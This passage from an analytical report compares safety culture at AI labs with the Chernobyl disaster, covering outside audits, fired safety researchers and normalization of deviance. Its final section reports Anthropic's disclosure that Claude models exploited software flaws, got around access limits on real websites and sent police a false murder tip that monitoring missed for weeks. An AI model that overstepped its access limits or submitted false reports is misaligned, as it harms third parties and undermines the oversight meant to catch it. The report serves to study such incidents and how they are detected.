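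The decision still contrasts with OpenAI's earlier conduct. In 2025 it released its research tool Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. It also released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying the model was not among its most advanced. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was also available for some time without a safety report.

### Outside review

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. This matters for safety because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November,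 the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine its data and publish a criticism of its reporting, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

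OpenAI worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Less than a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including the technical contact for METR in that investigation.

### Protection for people who raise concerns

The three researchers said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information.

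In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the company's safety committees and denied leaking information to the press. Tomek Korbak, the contact for METR, said he had tried to follow the rules while the company was still writing them. Mikita Balesni, who had been discussing safety commitments with other companies, said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email through access the company had given her for recruiting, and said she reported it within minutes.

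Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Joshua Achiam, who left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret, but that the kind of information they had mishandled mattered a great deal. His comments appear in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

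Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, the firings may have discouraged others from speaking up. INSAG warned that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and by Wang's account, she reported hers at once. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would let OpenAI protect its secrets without leaving employees to guess what is allowed.

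They also wrote in their letter that, until the week of the firings, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This is evidence against a steady decline since 2024. It is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account of growing restrictions, but he was mainly describing limits on publication, and conditions may have differed between teams or improved after he left.

### Weighing insiders' testimony

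Former employees know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as whether a team got its computing power or how long a model ran after an alarm. But unhappy employees are more likely to leave and to write about it. A sceptic writing in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, did not consider Leike a credible narrator and argued that there was little concrete evidence of OpenAI trivialising safety beyond claims from people who had "just lost an internal power struggle".

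Some departing staff also join competitors, which could give them a reason to make their old employer look bad. Five prominent departures from OpenAI in 2024 do not show a clear pattern of this kind.

| Person | What they said on or after leaving | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI | Co-founded a rival lab |
| Jan Leike | Safety had taken a back seat to products | Joined Anthropic |
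| John Schulman | Leaders were committed to alignment research | Joined Anthropic, then another rival |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI was marginalising AGI safety staff | Founded a non-profit |
| Miles Brundage | No leading lab was ready for AGI | Went into independent policy research |

Of the three who joined rivals, only Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety work when he left. Kokotajlo and Brundage were also critical, but neither joined a rival.

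爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay appeared, some readers said people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would help, but former employees who still hold shares could lose money if their criticism hurts the company, so shares are at least as likely to keep people quiet as to make them exaggerate.

Confidentiality may also prevent departing staff from saying all they know. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. The same limits make a general charge such as "the culture is broken" hard to test, because the person making it may not be able to give examples. Specific claims deserve more trust, especially when other evidence supports them. Fortune's reporting supported Leike's claim about computing power, and OpenAI's disclosures confirm that the escapes Robinson wrote about happened.

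A confidential survey of all of a company's current staff, like the one at US nuclear plants, would avoid relying on people who chose to leave. Without one, the petition Pacing the Frontier gives some idea of what current staff think. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. Some current staff are therefore also concerned about the pace of AI development, though they may not all share Robinson's view of the company's culture.

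## How far the Chernobyl comparison applies to AI labs

People who write about AI use "Chernobyl" as a measure of harm, as a name for a shock that would force governments to regulate, or as a description of what is wrong with the organisations that build AI. Only the third use depends on why the reactor exploded.

### Three uses of "Chernobyl"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV about a private remark by the head of an AI company. The executive thought the outlook so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". "Chernobyl-scale" is a loose measure of harm, because it could refer to the 30 or so people who died soon after the explosion, the thousands of later deaths in some projections, or the evacuation of 135,000 people.

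The executive called this the best case because he thought that governments would not step in effectively without such a disaster, and that a much bigger and perhaps irreversible one might then follow. Russell gave this fuller version in a podcast that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Russell was reporting the executive's view that only a disaster can save us, but Gardels attributes it to Russell himself. Russell did not name the executive, so outsiders cannot check the remark.

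Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, also uses Chernobyl to mean a shock. A year after the prize, he said that humanity may need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the dangers of AI, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs*. In November 2026, he told the Guardian that AI could cause a huge blackout or a week-long financial collapse as early as 2026 or 2027. He compared OpenAI's Hugging Face incident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant.

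*У человечества может появиться второй Чернобыль* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Hinton said a Chernobyl-like AI disaster was possible. Other coverage makes it sound certain. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) calls it only a matter of time, and Kennedy's (2026) headline presents it as a prediction: *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

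Chernobyl led to quick action on the control rods, which the Soviet authorities had failed to fix for more than two years. But the official account blamed the operators, and INSAG did not correct it until 1992. A shock can therefore make governments act before anyone properly understands the cause. The think tank CNAS (2025) also warned that an AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had set back nuclear power.

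Robinson's call for AI labs to work like nuclear plants is an example of the third use, a diagnosis of organisations. So is the work of Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, who apply research on past disasters to AI. They cite Chernobyl as a case of "permanent rush culture" and of organisations blaming operators for a wider failure. The case for applying nuclear lessons to AI labs has three premises:

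1. Chernobyl came partly from organisations that neglected known hazards.
2. AI labs face similar pressures, including tight schedules, weak outside regulation and poor sharing of warnings.
3. Remedies from the nuclear industry would also work in AI labs.

### Neglected hazards at Chernobyl

There is good evidence for the claim about Chernobyl, because the reactor's designers had known about the control rod fault since 1983. Kroll and colleagues argue that before major disasters, people usually knew about the hazards but did not act. They link Chernobyl to the Politburo's demand for faster construction of nuclear plants, which led the industry to ignore design flaws.

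Some of their details are wrong. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but INSAG still held in 1992 that the crew had let the reactivity margin fall below its limit. They also say the postponement on 25 April helped factories meet end-of-quarter quotas, but the quarter had two months left. Their broader point, that a system can fail when its parts work as designed, does not depend on these details, and the reactor's rods did work as designed.

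A sceptic could reply that every large organisation has known problems, most of which never cause an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, whatever the attitudes of the people in charge. The rod fault does not fit that explanation well, because the authorities could restrict the rods quickly once they wanted to.

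### Pressures on AI labs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that AI labs are prone to the same kind of failure. Normalization of deviance occurs when an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted to stop it had to prove it was unsafe.

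Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift and argue that all four are present at AI labs.

| Cause | Historical case | What they see at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Companies compete with one another, and the US with China |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger: earlier flights had survived damaged seals | People treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
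| Structural secrecy, when the way an organisation is divided up stops warnings from reaching decision-makers | Three Mile Island: operators handled faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers have left, saying that products came first |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

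Chernobyl is not one of the cases Barkett and colleagues use, though the Soviet nuclear industry also had production targets, a weak regulator and misplaced confidence in its record. One difference is that the Soviet designers broke written rules that had been in force for years, while AI labs have few mature standards to break. Barkett and colleagues note that in such a young field, whatever companies already do tends to become the standard. This makes deviance harder to identify.

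The evidence for schedule pressure is fairly strong because people inside the industry describe it themselves. Russell told the podcast that if the head of an AI company refused to release its next system until the control problem was solved, the company would go out of business and the investors would fire him. He added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. His claim that company staff admit they are "not really even working on" the problem of control is an exaggeration, since the main labs employ substantial safety teams, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge.

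The claim about poor sharing of warnings is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite departures such as Leike's as evidence that safety concerns do not reach decision-makers. But Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time, so they had evidently heard his concerns and set different priorities. The leaders were more like Chernobyl's chief design engineer, who knew about the flaw in the rods and did not fix it, than the operators, whom nobody had told.

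Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that these cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. To estimate that, researchers would also need to study organisations that faced the same pressures and had no accident.

They also accept that the evidence from AI labs fits a more favourable explanation, in which companies are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive versions of the labs' safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If standards are slipping, the rules should become looser and changes should follow competitors' actions. By this test, OpenAI's tighter security after the Hugging Face attack counts as learning, but it would take many such changes to show a pattern.

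### Whether nuclear remedies would work

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most cover the early history of nuclear technology, military strategy or international agreements. A newer group covers the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and recommends a strong safety culture and risk limits that companies set in advance.

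Critics of the analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply useful concepts, warn of policies that fail and widen the range of options people consider. This is a good reason to borrow INSAG's questions about organisations. But Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires closer similarity. There are at least three important differences.

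One difference is that reactor engineers could define a safe state as one in which the chain reaction had stopped and water was still cooling the fuel. They could also calculate the void coefficient and measure the effect of the control rods, which allowed the authorities to set a precise limit on rod positions after the accident. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Russell would require companies to prove that their systems are safe, but he told Handelsblatt that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI and fairly easy for an aircraft (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). Operators can switch a model off, but that does not undo what it has already done or show how the next version will behave.

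In his NDTV interview, Russell partly answered this by proposing that governments set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Some researchers in Hatz's review similarly want developers to show that risks stay below thresholds set beforehand. Both proposals require someone to estimate the risks, which is difficult when nobody fully understands the system. Much of INSAG's advice does not require such estimates. For example, a company can give its safety staff the power to stop a test without first agreeing on a complete definition of safety.

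A second difference is that AI can cause many more kinds of harm. The main danger at a nuclear plant is a release of radioactive material, whereas Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), lists the loss of an electricity grid or a city's water supply, and mass misdiagnosis. Kroll and colleagues describe a less dramatic case: a US healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

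A lab could be careful about one kind of harm and careless about another. INSAG asked organisations to give each issue the attention its significance warrants, but critics of AI companies disagree about which issues are most significant. Russell is most worried about people losing control of AI, while Kroll and colleagues think speculation about future catastrophes distracts from the harm existing systems do.

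AI models also change much faster than reactors. The RBMK design changed little between the discovery of the rod fault and the explosion, whereas OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months of shelving it. A safety analysis of one model may be out of date within months. But a lab's rules for approving tests and its channels for reporting problems can outlast several models, so nuclear safety advice about organisations should transfer to AI labs better than technical standards for particular equipment.

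Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install like an operating system. They argue that culture affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, a junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but this works only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster. They also cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue against a plan had little effect if colleagues saw it as an exercise. At an AI lab, encouraging staff to speak up will achieve little if their objections can never delay a launch.

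Bhardwaj thinks AI companies can start to regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry did, without waiting for governments, although he considers government regulation essential. He calls the companies "hostages of one another", because one firm's recklessness puts pressure on the rest to follow. They share an interest in preventing this, but they also compete for the same customers, and safety information can be commercially valuable. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting evidence from METR's assessment.

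### Audits of safety culture

Outside auditors could check whether a lab's safety culture is as good as the company says. Hatz describes proposals in which private auditors would examine AI companies' governance and security under public supervision, and public bodies would run the most safety-critical tests of models. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access. They also recommend an anonymous system for reporting incidents, like the one in US aviation, and safety teams that do not answer to the managers responsible for launches.

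An audit can also become a formality. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. An auditor should therefore examine what happened as well as the written policies: how often a safety objection delayed a launch, who overruled the objections that didn't, and how long incidents went unnoticed. A confidential staff survey would help, but results in the nuclear survey correlated only moderately with performance, so a culture score would be a rough guide at best.

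### Anthropic's disclosure compared with the Chernobyl test

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws, submitted forms and got around access limits on real websites. The following comparison with the Chernobyl test is original to this report. It focuses on one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

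**Prior review.** Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had considered some risks but missed that one. At Chernobyl, the staff treated the test as purely electrical and went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group. In both cases, the planners did not fully consider how the test could affect things beyond its immediate purpose.

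**Detection.** An Anthropic model sent the fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called this two-month delay "unacceptable". It actually lasted 81 days, and Anthropic did not notice the tip for the first 72.

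Anthropic had missed other incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across records that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. Automated checks picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious. It noticed the police tip 19 days later.

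Nobody could have overlooked the explosion at Chernobyl, but the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. When a company is slow to detect such incidents, a period without reported problems is weak evidence that the company is safe.

Chernobyl did far more harm than the police website incident. The website marked the tip as spam, nobody investigated it, and the police found no sign of a breach. Anthropic said that all the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic said only that it had briefed the White House about cases involving government websites.

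The police website's spam filter stopped the tip after Anthropic's own safeguards had failed to. INSAG criticised the blocking of the cooling system at Chernobyl even though it had not contributed to the explosion. By the same reasoning, the safeguards' failure deserves criticism even though the tip was stopped.

Anthropic shut down the automated process behind the tip and added a check for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which was a serious restriction for a company that tests models on web tasks.

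Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). This does not explain the police tip well, because the instructions had not forbidden the model to submit forms. Blaming the model alone would repeat the mistake INSAG made about the operators in 1986. Anthropic's new check and its suspension of internet access suggest that it also saw a problem in how it ran its tests.

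The police tip is more like the 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant than the Chernobyl explosion, because it was a warning that came before any major disaster. The lessons of Leningrad did not reach the operators at Chernobyl, but Anthropic published its report 11 days after finding the tip, so other AI companies can check whether their own tests have the same gap.
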